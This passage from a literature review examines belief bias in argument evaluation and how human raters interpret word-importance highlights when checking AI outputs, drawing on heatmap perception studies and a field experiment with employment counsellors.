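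| One end to the other (six steps) | 1.95 | 1.20 |
| Good argument over inconsistent argument | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Good argument over appeal to authority | 1.45 | not tested |

In their 2025 preprint, *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann conclude that belief affects ratings at least as much as argument quality does. This conclusion rests on comparing people at opposite ends of the belief scale. In the 2025 experiment, someone one step from neutral would rate an argument 0.20 points differently from a neutral person, less than a third of the 0.68-point difference between good and inconsistent arguments. Even someone at the end of the scale would differ from a neutral person by only 0.60 points. For raters with weak beliefs, argument quality should matter considerably more than whether they agree with the argument.

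The figure of 0.20 is an average slope, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.25. The relationship also had a slight but statistically significant curve, so a step towards belief may have had a larger or smaller effect than a step towards disbelief. The subtler the flaws in the bad arguments, the more important belief would look compared with argument quality.

Other experiments support a gradual increase. Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, had 124 students rate arguments of about 120 words on issues such as animal testing and school uniforms. Bias grew linearly with the strength of the students' prior opinions and was greatest at the two ends of the scale. It also seemed to grow faster among students who cared more and had thought more about an issue, but this trend (p = 0.015) missed the study's strict cut-off of 0.01. Edwards and Smith (1996),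 in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, likewise found that emotional conviction affected the size and form of the bias. Wolfe and Kurby, however, found no consistent effect of how important students considered a topic.

Nearly all this evidence concerns politics and morals. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, found the same kind of bias about immigration among 840 British adults. When Kares, Vesper and colleagues gave 723 psychology students summaries of invented studies, the students found results that suited their politics more credible, but the quality of a study's methods still strongly predicted their ratings. A rater who vaguely recalls the date of a treaty has much less at stake than these participants. If emotional conviction adds to the bias, estimates from political arguments may be too high for such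 a rater, even at the same step on the belief scale.

### Why belief changes the rating

Edwards and Smith propose that people look harder for faults in arguments they disagree with. On their account, reading an argument automatically brings to mind what the reader already believes about the issue. If the argument conflicts with those beliefs, the reader deliberately searches memory for material to undermine it, and what they find lowers their rating of the argument. Their participants did spend longer on arguments they disagreed with and produced more objections to them. A neutral reader has no belief for the argument to conflict with, so on this account they would not start this search.

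Wolfe and Kurby's students may have examined arguments that went against their beliefs more closely, but this did not help them separate relevant reasons from irrelevant ones. They may have been looking for any reason to reject these arguments, even a poor one.

Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues tested a different explanation, that readers who agree with an argument, such as one for legal abortion, may recall other supporting points and give the argument credit for them. If so, they should later mistakenly remember reading statements they agree with that were not in the text. The researchers gave participants a surprise memory test with ten statements for each argument, some from the argument and some new.

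For good arguments, belief did not affect how confidently participants recognised statements. For inconsistent arguments, confidence was 0.24 points higher on a six-point scale for the most congenial statements than for the least congenial, whether or not the statements had been in the text. The researchers conclude that memory is not the general explanation. They suggest that people sometimes replace a hard question, such as how well conflicting evidence supports a conclusion, with the easier question of whether they believe the conclusion.

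Belief bias also depends on how people give their judgement. In *Effects of training and instruction on analytic and belief-based reasoning processes* (2009), participants learned the law of large numbers, which says that larger samples are more trustworthy. The training removed belief bias from their written justifications but not from their ratings on a scale. Instructions to reason independently of the context did not reduce the bias. Thompson and Evans similarly found that believability strongly influenced people's ratings of argument strength but had relatively little influence on their written reasons. Raters who only click a number may therefore be more prone to the bias than raters who must explain each grade.

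### Do strong beliefs sharpen judgement?

One result suggests that people with no opinion might be worse at judging arguments. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) analysed ratings of good and bad political arguments. When they treated the ratings as a continuous scale, good arguments scored higher than bad ones by a similar margin whatever participants believed. But when they divided the ratings into two categories and applied signal detection theory, sensitivity to argument quality rose with the strength of participants' beliefs. They had not expected this, since some syllogism studies had reported that people are worse at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusions are believable.

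Both results can come from the same data because, as with syllogisms, equal gaps in acceptance rates need not mean equal sensitivity. If neutral people accept 60% of good arguments and 40% of bad ones, while believers accept 90% and 70%, the gap is 20 percentage points in each group, but d′ is 0.51 for the neutral people and 0.76 for the believers. Deans-Browne and Singmann suspect that the results conflict because the two analyses rest on different assumptions.

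It's also unclear what the finding would mean for neutral raters. "Strength of belief" could mean agreement with a claim or conviction in either direction, and neutral people would be the worst judges only on the second reading. If Wolfe and Kurby's data show any difference, it is in the opposite direction. The safest conclusion from the two studies is that nobody has shown a reliable difference in sensitivity between people with strong opinions and people without them.

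### When prior beliefs should count

Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, base a theory of argument strength on Bayesian probability, which describes how a reasonable person should revise a belief in light of evidence. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues explain that, in this model, prior beliefs should have a sizable effect on how good an argument seems, so finding such an effect doesn't prove that people are irrational. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues, in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, go further and question whether reasoning research needs the contrast between logic and belief.

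Bayes' rule can be written as

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the ratio is 3, a reader who thought the claim 50% likely should now think it 75% likely, and a reader who began at 90% should move to about 96%. The second reader is right to rate the argument higher if a good argument is one that leaves the reader convinced, but both should give the same rating if a good argument is one whose evidence strongly supports the claim, because the ratio is 3 for both of them.

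The Bayesian defence therefore works best when the question is whether a claim is true. Participants in the 2025 experiment rated how well the evidence supported the conclusion, and their prior belief in the conclusion should not affect that rating. One exception is that a reader can reasonably use prior beliefs to judge how reliable a source is. Hahn, Harris and Corner argue in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that the Bayesian approach can also take this reliability into account.

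Two readers might see a source assert a claim, and both might think the source equally likely to be perfectly reliable or useless, where a useless source asserts the claim half the time whether or not it is true. The reader who already thought the claim 90% likely should raise the probability that the source is reliable from 50% to 64%, while the reader who thought it 10% likely should lower that probability to 17%. They then have good grounds to disagree about how much the source's other evidence is worth.

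This defence can't justify everything Wolfe and Kurby's students did. Belief made the students more willing to accept irrelevant reasons as well as relevant ones. The number of men in violent programmes, for example, has no bearing on whether television causes violence, so its likelihood ratio is 1 however much the reader trusts the source.

Bayes' rule also implies that evidence for a claim should never make readers less confident in it, unless they have grounds to suspect the source. On average, the opinions of Bardolph and Coulson's students became more favourable after six supporting arguments, became less favourable after six opposing ones, and did not change after an even mixture, even though the students' ratings of the arguments were biased. This is consistent with Bayesian updating, but it doesn't show that the students gave the evidence as much weight as it deserved.

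Raters who judge whether an answer is true may use what they already know, but they should rely on a prior belief only if it rests on knowledge separate from the evidence on the screen. Otherwise, a rater who learned a claim from the web page that the model cites would count that page twice as evidence.

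## What belief bias would predict for a rater who sees highlighted words

A rater who checks a model's answer against a passage does much the same job as a student who checks whether a syllogism's conclusion follows from its premises. In the parliament example, "Canberra" is believable but doesn't follow from the passage, and the students in the 1983 study made most of their mistakes on problems of this kind.

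Belief bias therefore predicts that many raters will accept "Canberra" whether or not any words are highlighted. Predicting that highlights make matters worse requires a further assumption about how people read them. One possibility is that raters look mainly at the highlighted words and judge the answer from those rather than from the full premises. If the highlighted words are "parliament" and "Canberra", a prior belief can easily supply the missing connection between them. The same way of reading would help raters notice the error if the highlights fell on "Melbourne" and "1927" instead. So the effect of highlights also depends on which words they mark.

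### Where grading differs from a syllogism

Students in syllogism experiments know what the premises are for, but the purpose of a highlight is less obvious. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, define a highlight as marking the part of a text that was important to the model's decision. They warn that readers may also assume an intention, such as that the model summarised the text before deciding, or that it was trying to justify a decision it had already made. Under either assumption, the marked words should be good evidence for the answer, but the definition doesn't guarantee this.

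People also use what they already believe to fill in what other displays leave out. In the user study in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants saw how much each feature had contributed to a model's prediction about an applicant. Four of them took this as evidence of which way to change a feature to get a different prediction. But a feature that counts against an applicant at its present value may count even more against them at a higher one. Sarpong and Commey call this confusion of attribution with causal effect a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes domains.

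A syllogism also contains everything needed to judge it, whereas a rater may need outside knowledge to judge an AI output. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) points out that people can check an AI recommendation, with or without an explanation, only if they know enough about the task. A rater may have good reason to trust or distrust the model, but a syllogism has no author with a track record.

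How much weight a rater may give a prior belief depends on what they are judging. A rater who was 90% sure that the answer was Canberra should ignore that belief when judging whether the passage supports the answer. When judging whether the answer is correct, they may start from 90% and lower that figure in light of the passage, but they should not count the belief twice by reading the passage or the highlights in its favour.

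### Three kinds of prior belief

A rater can have prior beliefs about the answer, about how reliable the model is, and about what good evidence looks like. This division follows *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), in which 26 people thought aloud as they used a model's predictions. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Each biography came with the model's guess and, on some trials, highlights on the ten words an attribution method scored as most influential. Red words supported the guess and blue words counted against it.

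Participants' beliefs about the answer affected how much attention they paid to the explanation. One participant, who knew that some truck drivers earn good money, ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Participants who felt sure and agreed with the model sometimes decided without looking at the explanation. Those with only a weak hunch looked more closely, and tended to defer to the model if they found nothing wrong or couldn't understand what they saw.

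Raters can reasonably use their beliefs about a model's reliability to judge whether its answer is correct. A rater who knows nothing about a treaty, but knows that the model gets 80% of treaty dates right, should start by giving its answer an 80% chance of being correct. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people moved their beliefs towards an AI's advice, and its estimates suggest that they gave the advice more weight the more accurate they thought the AI was. They also held on to their own first assessments, even though the AI was often more accurate. So raters won't necessarily trust a model too much. But highlights could raise their trust without good reason if a model that shows its workings looks more competent to them.

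Beliefs about good evidence concern which words should matter. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a user who trusts a model less because its highlights fall on punctuation rather than content words. A rater may hold fairly firm beliefs of this kind while having a weak opinion about the answer, or none. For example, someone who has never heard of the treaty still expects its date to come from a sentence about the signing.

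Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, built a mathematical model of how such beliefs work. In their theory, readers start with a guess about what the AI will say, then compare its highlights with the ones they would have drawn themselves for each possible answer. With two possible answers, their equations reduce to

log-odds after = log-odds before + λ(s₁ − s₂)

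Here s₁ and s₂ are the similarities, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the highlights and what the reader would have marked for each answer, and λ sets how much similarity matters. If λ is 2 and the similarity is 0.8 for Canberra and 0.3 for Melbourne, the log-odds of Canberra rise by 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Yang et al. tested the theory by asking people to predict how an image classifier would label pictures. The theory's predictions correlated strongly (0.86) with the participants' predictions. In this simulation task, a highlight is real evidence about what the classifier will do. Raters who applied the same rule to a verification task would treat a highlight's resemblance to their own expectations as evidence that the answer is correct.

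Raters are sometimes right to rely on what they already believe. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove that people with no knowledge of the task cannot use an explanation derived only from the model to recognise its errors any better than they could from seeing its prediction alone. They imagine an alien who understands no human language and is sorting articles by topic. From a highlight on "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string of characters with sport, but not whether the link is right.

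A person can do better than the alien by asking whether a highlighted word is relevant, but their answer can be wrong. One model that detected fake hotel reviews relied on the word "Chicago", which most people would call irrelevant. The word was informative because the fake reviews in the training data were about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a review tend to leave out specific details such as the neighbourhood. Readers can therefore catch errors from highlights only by using their beliefs about evidence, but those same beliefs can cause highlights to mislead them.

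### The two accounts in log-odds

The cue account and the belief-bias account are easier to compare in log-odds. If p is the probability that a rater gives to an answer, the log-odds are L = ln(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90 have log-odds of −2.20, 0 and 2.20. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which adds the natural log of that ratio to the log-odds.

On the cue account, highlights add a fixed amount b whatever the rater believes. On the belief-bias account, the amount they add is proportional to the rater's prior log-odds, with a factor k:

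cue account: L′ = L + b

belief-bias account: L′ = L + kL

L′ is the rater's log-odds after seeing the highlights. Suppose that highlights double the rater's odds that an answer is correct (b = ln 2), or that the rater counts their prior belief 1.3 times (k = 0.3). These values are invented, and the formulas only illustrate the two accounts.

| Probability before highlights | After, on the cue account | After, on the belief-bias account |
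|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A rater who starts with 0.90 confidence in the model's answer ends at about 0.95 under both the cue account and the belief-bias account, so an experiment in which everyone already expects that answer can't distinguish them. A rater who starts at 0.50 moves to 0.67 under the cue account but doesn't move under the belief-bias account. For a rater who starts at 0.10, the cue account predicts a rise in confidence and the belief-bias account predicts a fall.

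Making the shift proportional to prior belief fits the finding that bias in judging everyday arguments grows roughly linearly with the strength of a person's opinion. But participants in those studies rated their agreement rather than a probability, and they saw no highlights, so k could be zero even if people are strongly biased without highlights.

The table treats every shift as a distortion, which assumes that the highlights carry no information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that this holds for an ideal reasoner. Software computes the highlights from the input and the model's prediction, so someone who has already drawn every inference from those two things learns nothing more. Real raters miss things, and a highlight can help them by pointing to a sentence they skipped. Their beliefs should then change because of what the sentence says. A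 shift that occurs even when the highlighted words have no bearing on the answer is a distortion.

The two accounts also differ in how highlights change grades. If raters accept any answer they think more likely than not to be correct, multiplying their log-odds by 1.3 makes them more confident but never moves their probability across 0.50. On the belief-bias account, highlights therefore change a verdict only when other evidence has brought that probability close to 0.50. Suppose a rater is 90% sure of Canberra, then skims the passage and finds its contents 15 times more probable if the answer is wrong than if it is right. The odds fall from 9 to 0.6, a probability of 0.38, and the rater should reject the answer. If the highlights then add 0.3 times the prior log-odds, the probability rises to 0.54 and the rater accepts it.

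A cue that doubled the odds would have much the same effect on this rater, raising the probability to 0.55. But it would also change the verdict of a rater who had no opinion beforehand and put the probability at 0.40 after reading the passage, by raising it to 0.57.

### How to tell the accounts apart

One test is whether the effect of highlights shrinks as prior beliefs weaken. In log-odds, the cue account predicts a constant effect, while the belief-bias account predicts one that shrinks to zero at a prior of 0.50. Percentage points can hide this difference. In the table, the cue effect falls from 17 points at 0.50 to 5 at 0.90, though the cue is equally strong throughout, and the belief-bias effect rises from zero at 0.50 to about 6 points at 0.80 and then falls. A researcher who compared only moderately and extremely confident raters in percentage points could easily conclude that belief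 makes no difference.

The belief-bias account also predicts that highlights will move each rater's judgement toward what that rater already believes, while the cue account predicts that they will move all raters' judgements in the same direction. Researchers could test this more sharply by highlighting the same words for everyone but telling some raters that the marks come from an error detector. This should reverse the effect of a cue, because an error mark counts against the answer, but it should change little on the simplest version of the belief-bias account.

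In signal detection terms, a cue in favour of the output lowers the threshold c for all answers. Belief bias lowers it for answers that the rater finds believable and raises it for the others, so an average over all answers could show no change. Neither effect has to reduce sensitivity among answers that a rater finds equally believable.

Both accounts could be partly right. In that case L′ = (1 + k)L + b, and a graph of raters' final log-odds against their prior log-odds is a straight line whose height depends on the cue (b) and whose slope depends on belief bias (k). Researchers would need to ask for each rater's belief before showing the highlights. They would also need a comparison group that rates the same answers twice without highlights, because people report their beliefs inconsistently, which flattens the line and could hide a positive k.

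The slope might also fall, which would mean highlights make people rely less on their own beliefs. In the think-aloud study, one participant complained that highlights made them "think less", and another described scanning the coloured words instead of reading on. Chen, Liao and colleagues conclude that feature-based explanations such as these highlights disrupted people's natural intuition.

The size of the cue may also depend on how strong a rater's belief is. The participants who deferred to the model were often the ones with weak hunches. Chen, Feng and colleagues likewise found that people agreed with a model more when they could not tell what its features meant, but their study had no condition without explanations, so they could not separate the effect of the display from that of the prediction. If b is largest for raters with no opinion, highlights would affect them even more than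 the table suggests. However, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes decades of research in which people often revised their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires, so a highlight that seems to double the odds may raise a rater's odds by less than that.

Beliefs about evidence can also make the tests harder to interpret. In the formula derived from Yang and his co-authors' theory, as in the cue account, the shift doesn't depend on the prior probability of the answer. But it does depend on which words the rater would have highlighted, so two raters who both start at 0.50 could move in opposite directions. If researchers asked only about the answer, they would see a small average effect and miss the influence of belief. They could avoid this by asking some raters to mark the words they consider important before showing them the model's highlights.

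### When a highlight conflicts with a belief

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) argues that explanations do harm by drawing attention to conflicts between a person's simple picture of which features lead to which outcomes and the picture they attribute to the model. A short, explicit explanation makes such a conflict hard to overlook, so people give the disputed feature too much weight and neglect other relevant information.

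Researchers tested this in a field experiment at a public employment service in the European Union. Counsellors rated newly registered people's risk of long-term unemployment as low, medium or high. All the counsellors saw a model's assessment, which they could keep or change. At three of the six job centres, the 79 counsellors also saw the six features that had contributed most to the assessment, according to a method based on Shapley values. The other 77 counsellors saw no explanation. The researchers later checked who had stayed unemployed for a year or more.

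The conflict concerned college education. The model tended to associate it with higher risk, but counselors who saw no explanations tended to lower the model's assessment for graduates, so the researchers inferred that counselors believed the opposite. Among 5,728 people whom the model rated as high risk, showing the explanation reduced the accuracy of counselors' assessments by 3.5 percentage points when it did not list college education, and by a further 10.4 points when it did. Most of this further loss came from cases in which counselors overrode the model.

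In this argument, as in the belief-bias account, the effect depends on what people already believe. The argument also implies that highlights should have little effect on raters with no relevant beliefs, because the highlights have nothing to conflict with. But the formula uses the same k for believers and doubters, whereas Wan and his co-authors expect the greatest effect where belief and display disagree. A larger k for doubters could represent this. If k were 0.3 for raters who believe an answer and 0.6 for those who doubt it, a doubter at 0.10 would fall to 0.03 instead of 0.05.

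The loss of accuracy is hard to explain as a simple cue in favour of the model, because such a cue would lead counselors to keep more of the model's assessments. In the comparison group, the assessments of graduates that counselors kept were about 16 points more accurate than those they overrode, after allowing for the model's risk score. Keeping more of them should have improved accuracy, unless the extra ones were unusually poor. The loss fits better with counselors following their own belief about graduates, or with the distraction that the researchers describe.

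The changes in confidence fit the cue account better than the belief-bias account. When college education was on the list, counselors became more confident if they kept the model's assessment (by 0.17 on a five-point scale) and less confident if they overrode it (by 0.16). Belief bias would predict that a counselor who thinks graduates find work easily would feel surer about lowering the risk after seeing "college" on the list.

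An earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), did find something like that. Counselors were more confident when the list contained features that they themselves relied on, by 0.28 points when four or more features matched, compared with none. Counselors who lowered a risk assessment were also about 0.1 points more confident when the list included at least two features that usually led them to lower it, such as college education. The two analyses may differ because the 2022 paper counted matches across several features and included all risk levels, while the 2024 paper looked only at college education and high-risk assessments. The confidence results don't clearly favour either account.

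The reported analyses also don't show whether the explanation made counselors override the model more or less often, although this would best distinguish the accounts. Comparing accuracy among overridden cases can't replace this, because the explanation may have changed which cases counselors overrode. The researchers inferred a single belief for all counselors from the comparison group's overrides and did not ask anyone what they thought. With only three job centres in each group, local differences in how counselors treat graduates could account for part of the result.

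The display was also more explicit than most text highlights because it showed each feature's effect on the risk. A counselor could see, for example, that college education had raised someone's predicted risk. An orange highlight on "Canberra" doesn't show how the word affected the model's answer. A rater who remembers that the parliament was in Melbourne might take the highlight as proof that a familiar association misled the model, or might wonder whether they had missed something in the passage.

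## Experiments on how people read word-importance heatmaps

Raters may not interpret highlights as the designer intended. Schuff and colleagues studied interpretation separately from grading, by asking people how important they thought particular highlighted words had been to a model.

Fifty crowdworkers each saw 150 short sentences from online reviews, such as "Great Service, Thanks Don." They believed that a model was classifying the sentiment of each sentence and that redder words had influenced it more. They rated how important one randomly chosen word in each sentence was to the model, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). This gave 7,500 ratings.

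The colours were random and differed between participants. "Horrible" might be almost white and the full stop after it deep red. Real attribution scores for a sentiment model would probably often make "horrible" red, and then nobody could tell whether participants rated it highly because of its colour or its meaning.

### What the statistical model estimates

No rating is the correct one for a given shade of red, so Schuff and colleagues did not score the answers as right or wrong. They estimated how ratings changed with each property of a word when its other properties stayed the same. Their statistical model, an ordinal generalised additive mixed model, assumes that each word has some perceived importance on a continuous scale, which the participant then converts into a rating from 1 to 7. Slightly simplified, the model is

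perceived importance = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentiment) + … + u + v × colour

Each f is a curve that the software fits to the data. The last two terms allow for differences between people, where u is a participant's general tendency to give high ratings and v is how much more or less than average that participant responds to colour. If only colour mattered, all the curves except f₁ would be flat.

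Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, so participants mostly read the display as intended. But five other factors also had an effect, including word length and sentence length. Participants rated longer words as more important, perhaps because the coloured area was larger, but only up to about eight letters, after which ratings fell. They rated words in longer sentences as less important. Ratings also rose during the session, possibly because participants began cautiously to leave room for more extreme cases. The same shade of red got a lower rating when other words in the sentence were redder.

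In the parliament example, the date "1927" shows that Canberra is the wrong answer for 1920. But "1927" is half as long as "Canberra", so if both had the same colour, a rater might think that "1927" had mattered less just because it is shorter. The fifth factor was sentiment.

### Sentiment and attribute substitution

Schuff and colleagues chose only one factor, word sentiment, to detect belief bias. They took each word's sentiment from a published list that scores words from −1 to 1. Participants gave the lowest ratings to slightly positive words and higher ratings to words nearer either extreme (p = 0.0065).

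The researchers put this down to attribute substitution, meaning that participants partly replaced the hard question of what mattered to a model with the easier one of what would have mattered to them. Some participants' comments support this. One couldn't see why a full stop would be important and rated it 3, although it was red. Another thought the word "it" was meaningless on its own but rated it 7, apparently because of the colour.

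The belief here is about which words are good evidence, not which answer is right. Nobody asked the participants what they believed, so the word list is a proxy for their opinions. Strongly emotional words may also simply attract attention.

The person who doubted the red full stop may have been right about the model, even if they misread the display. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on meaningless strings of words and punctuation with random labels, so that no token or position could help to predict the label. In one comparison, a simple gradient method gave its top score far too often to the start of the text, and integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas.

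The belief-bias account would gain more support if the same shade of red raised perceived importance more for "horrible" than for a neutral word. Schuff and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect of colour depended on sentiment (p = 0.08). Sentiment may have added a similar amount to perceived importance at every shade.

### Which effects appeared again

The 2022 paper includes two further studies. In the first, 25 German speakers rated words in sentences that a model was supposedly fact-checking, again with random colours. In the second, 60 new participants rated English reviews coloured by applying integrated gradients to a real sentiment model. Each person saw three kinds of display, so only a third of the 9,000 ratings were of the ordinary heatmap.

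*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) then repeated the design with Wikipedia sentences and another supposed fact-checking task. It analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw colours based on Shapley values. The table gives p-values from all five heatmap studies for sentiment and for every factor that was significant in more than one study.

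| Factor | English reviews, random | German facts, random | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| Word length | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| Position in session | 0.0001 | <0.0001 | 0.26 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| Colour rank in sentence | <0.0001 | 0.70 | 0.0002 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
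| Sentence length | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Grammatical role | 0.24 | <0.0001 | 0.34 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| Capital letters | 0.16 | 0.0005 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Sentiment | 0.0065 | not tested | 0.063 | not tested | not tested |

Word length was the only distorting factor that was significant every time. Jacovi and colleagues report reproducing the effect of capital letters with both kinds of colours, but the p-value of 0.71 for Shapley values contradicts this.

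The evidence for an effect of sentiment is weak. The effect was not significant in the study that used integrated gradients, but it may well have been present. That study had less than half as many heatmap ratings as the first, and its colours probably correlated with sentiment closely enough to make their effects hard to separate. The first study's result isn't very secure either. Schuff and colleagues tested ten factors, and a strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005. Word length easily meets that threshold, but sentiment narrowly misses it.

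The results for grammatical role may be another sign of belief. In the German study, participants gave especially high ratings to numbers and to expressions of time such as "today", about one point higher than to punctuation marks of the same colour. Schuff and colleagues suggest that such words matter more for judging facts than for judging sentiment. If so, participants were again drawing on their own idea of good evidence, and "1927" might be rated higher for being a number, which would partly offset the lower rating it gets for being short.

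### Neighbouring words

Jacovi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the colour of one word affects how people read the next. For example, "York" might seem more important if "New" is deep red. They distinguished neighbouring words that form a familiar phrase, such as "ice hockey", from those that are only adjacent.

When the colours were random, the rating of a moderately red word moved towards the colour of the word on its left if the two formed a phrase. The researchers call this assimilation. If a neighbour on either side did not form a phrase with the word, the rating moved away from that neighbour's colour, which they call contrast. They suggest that people take in a phrase as a whole but compare unrelated words with each other.

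The details did not replicate well. With colours based on Shapley values, only right-hand neighbours in the same phrase had a significant effect, and these were the one kind that had shown no effect with random colours. Two of the three significant results with random colours were also borderline (p = 0.038 and 0.049). Neighbouring words probably affect how people read a highlight, but a designer couldn't yet predict the direction of the effect.

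An obvious remedy is to score phrases instead of words. *CafGa* (2025) lets users choose how to group words before it calculates attributions, so "New York" could receive a single score. In the user study, ten people created explanations with the tool, and experts compared these with automatically generated ones. The study tested whether the explanations seem good, but not whether people read them more accurately.

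### Bar charts and corrected colours

The other two displays in the integrated-gradients study were meant to reduce the distortions. One replaced the colours with a bar chart in a separate area of the screen. All the bars had the same width, and each bar's height showed its word's score on a fixed scale from 0 to 1.

The bars removed the effect of word length (p = 0.38), as the researchers had predicted. A word's rank in the sentence still affected its rating (p < 0.0001), although they had expected the fixed scale to stop participants from comparing words. The result for sentiment was almost the same as with the heatmap (p = 0.051). That makes sense if the effect comes from the word's meaning, which a bar chart doesn't change.

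The other display kept the heatmap but adjusted its colours, using the statistical model from the first study:

1. Predict how important a word will seem, given its colour, length, sentiment and other properties.
2. Predict how important the original colour would seem on a neutral reference word.
3. Make the word slightly paler if the first prediction is higher, or slightly redder if it is lower.
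4. Repeat this for every word many times over, because each change affects how the other words rank.

In one review, this made "thanks" paler and "many" redder. In the published examples, the procedure removed between 76% and 100% of the bias that the statistical model predicted, but it worked less well on people. Word length still affected ratings (p = 0.02). Sentence length also affected them (p < 0.0001), though it had made no significant difference with the ordinary heatmap. Ratings did not drift significantly during the session with the ordinary heatmap in this study, so there was little drift to correct, although Schuff and colleagues count its removal as a success.

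Sentiment also had a significant effect with the corrected colours (p = 0.002), even though the correction was meant to account for it. The researchers suspect that belief biases differ more from person to person, so a correction would have to adapt to each reader. Their statistical model could not detect such differences because it fitted a single sentiment curve for everyone.

People may not want bar charts, even if the bars are easier to read correctly. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each classified 200 research articles with the help of a model. The display showed the model's attention weights as background colour, as the darkness of the text or as a bar under each word. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the helpfulness of the highlighted words at 2.58 out of 5 with background colour and 1.75 with bars.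 They also found the bars the most frustrating display, at 49 out of 100, against 30 for background colour and 28 for plain text.

These figures are rough because the study had only five participants, and a display that feels helpful can still mislead. The dissertation *Human-centered explainable artificial intelligence for natural language processing* found a similar gap between how predictable language systems seem and how predictable they are. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), most participants disliked word highlights on suspected fake reviews because nothing connected the marked words to the model's reasoning. They suggested marking fewer words and adding notes on why each one mattered. Such notes would leave less for readers to fill in from their own beliefs, but none of these recent studies measured whether people misread the highlights.

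### Visual effects, beliefs and grades

These experiments give much stronger evidence of visual distortions than of distortions by belief. An effect of belief should have been easier to find in sentences from reviews, since nearly everyone expects "horrible" to matter in a negative review. If the effect is small and uncertain there, it may be smaller still for raters who have only a vague idea of what good evidence would look like.

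The evidence from images is stronger. To test their theory, Yang and colleagues measured beliefs about evidence directly by asking people to outline the parts of 89 images that they considered important for a given label. These outlines helped to predict how other participants read the highlights. But those participants were predicting the classifier's answer, while Schuff and colleagues asked only about importance, so the difference in results may come from the task as much as from the use of images instead of text.

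The heatmap studies also had no condition without highlights. Participants who saw a plain sentence would have had little except their own opinion to rely on, so sentiment might have affected their ratings far more. Highlights may therefore have made people rely less on their beliefs about which words mattered, although the belief-bias account predicts the opposite. The instructions probably contributed to this, because they made the colours the focus of the task. A rater paid to grade answers might hardly look at the highlights.

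Most importantly, the participants never judged an output. A person can overestimate the importance of "horrible" and still notice that the model has called a bad review good, or read every colour correctly and still accept "Canberra". *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with highlights on images and text, lists misreading the relevance of features as one bias and inferring that the AI is correct when it highlights informative areas as another. A bar chart that corrected the first bias could leave the second unchanged.

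## Experiments on predicting and choosing between models from highlights

Two experiments from 2021 by González and colleagues were designed explicitly to test belief bias. Crowdworkers used highlights to predict a model's behaviour and to choose between models. The models are now dated. They were versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, and they answered questions by marking a stretch of words in a Wikipedia passage instead of writing a reply.

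### Predicting a good model and an odd one

In the first experiment, participants read a question and a passage and marked the words they thought the model had chosen as its answer. After each question, they saw the model's real answer. The instructions were to guess the model's answer, whether right or wrong, so this was a simulation task. The 123 participants answered 35 questions each, for a total of about 4,300 answers.

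The good model answered about 75% of the questions correctly, and the odd one about 15%. The odd model took the last word of the question and marked the first place where that word appeared in the passage. For example, one question asked when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded. The answer in the passage is the 9th century, but the odd model's rule leads to the word "recorded".

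Each group saw either plain text, highlights from simple gradients, or highlights from integrated gradients. The table leaves out each participant's first 15 questions, which González and colleagues treated as practice.

| Model | Highlights | Matched the model | Chose the true answer | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | None | 45% | 46% | 35 |
| Good | Gradients | 79% | 81% | 47 |
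| Good | Integrated gradients | 84% | 88% | 36 |
| Odd | None | 16% | 48% | 34 |
| Odd | Gradients | 69% | 6% | 33 |
| Odd | Integrated gradients | 58% | 22% | 17 |

Without highlights, people chose the true answer about equally often whichever model they were predicting. They never learned the odd rule, even though they saw the model's answer after every question. With highlights, people's predictions followed the model. Perfect predictions would have matched the true answer 75% of the time for the good model and 15% for the odd one, and the groups with highlights came fairly close to those rates.

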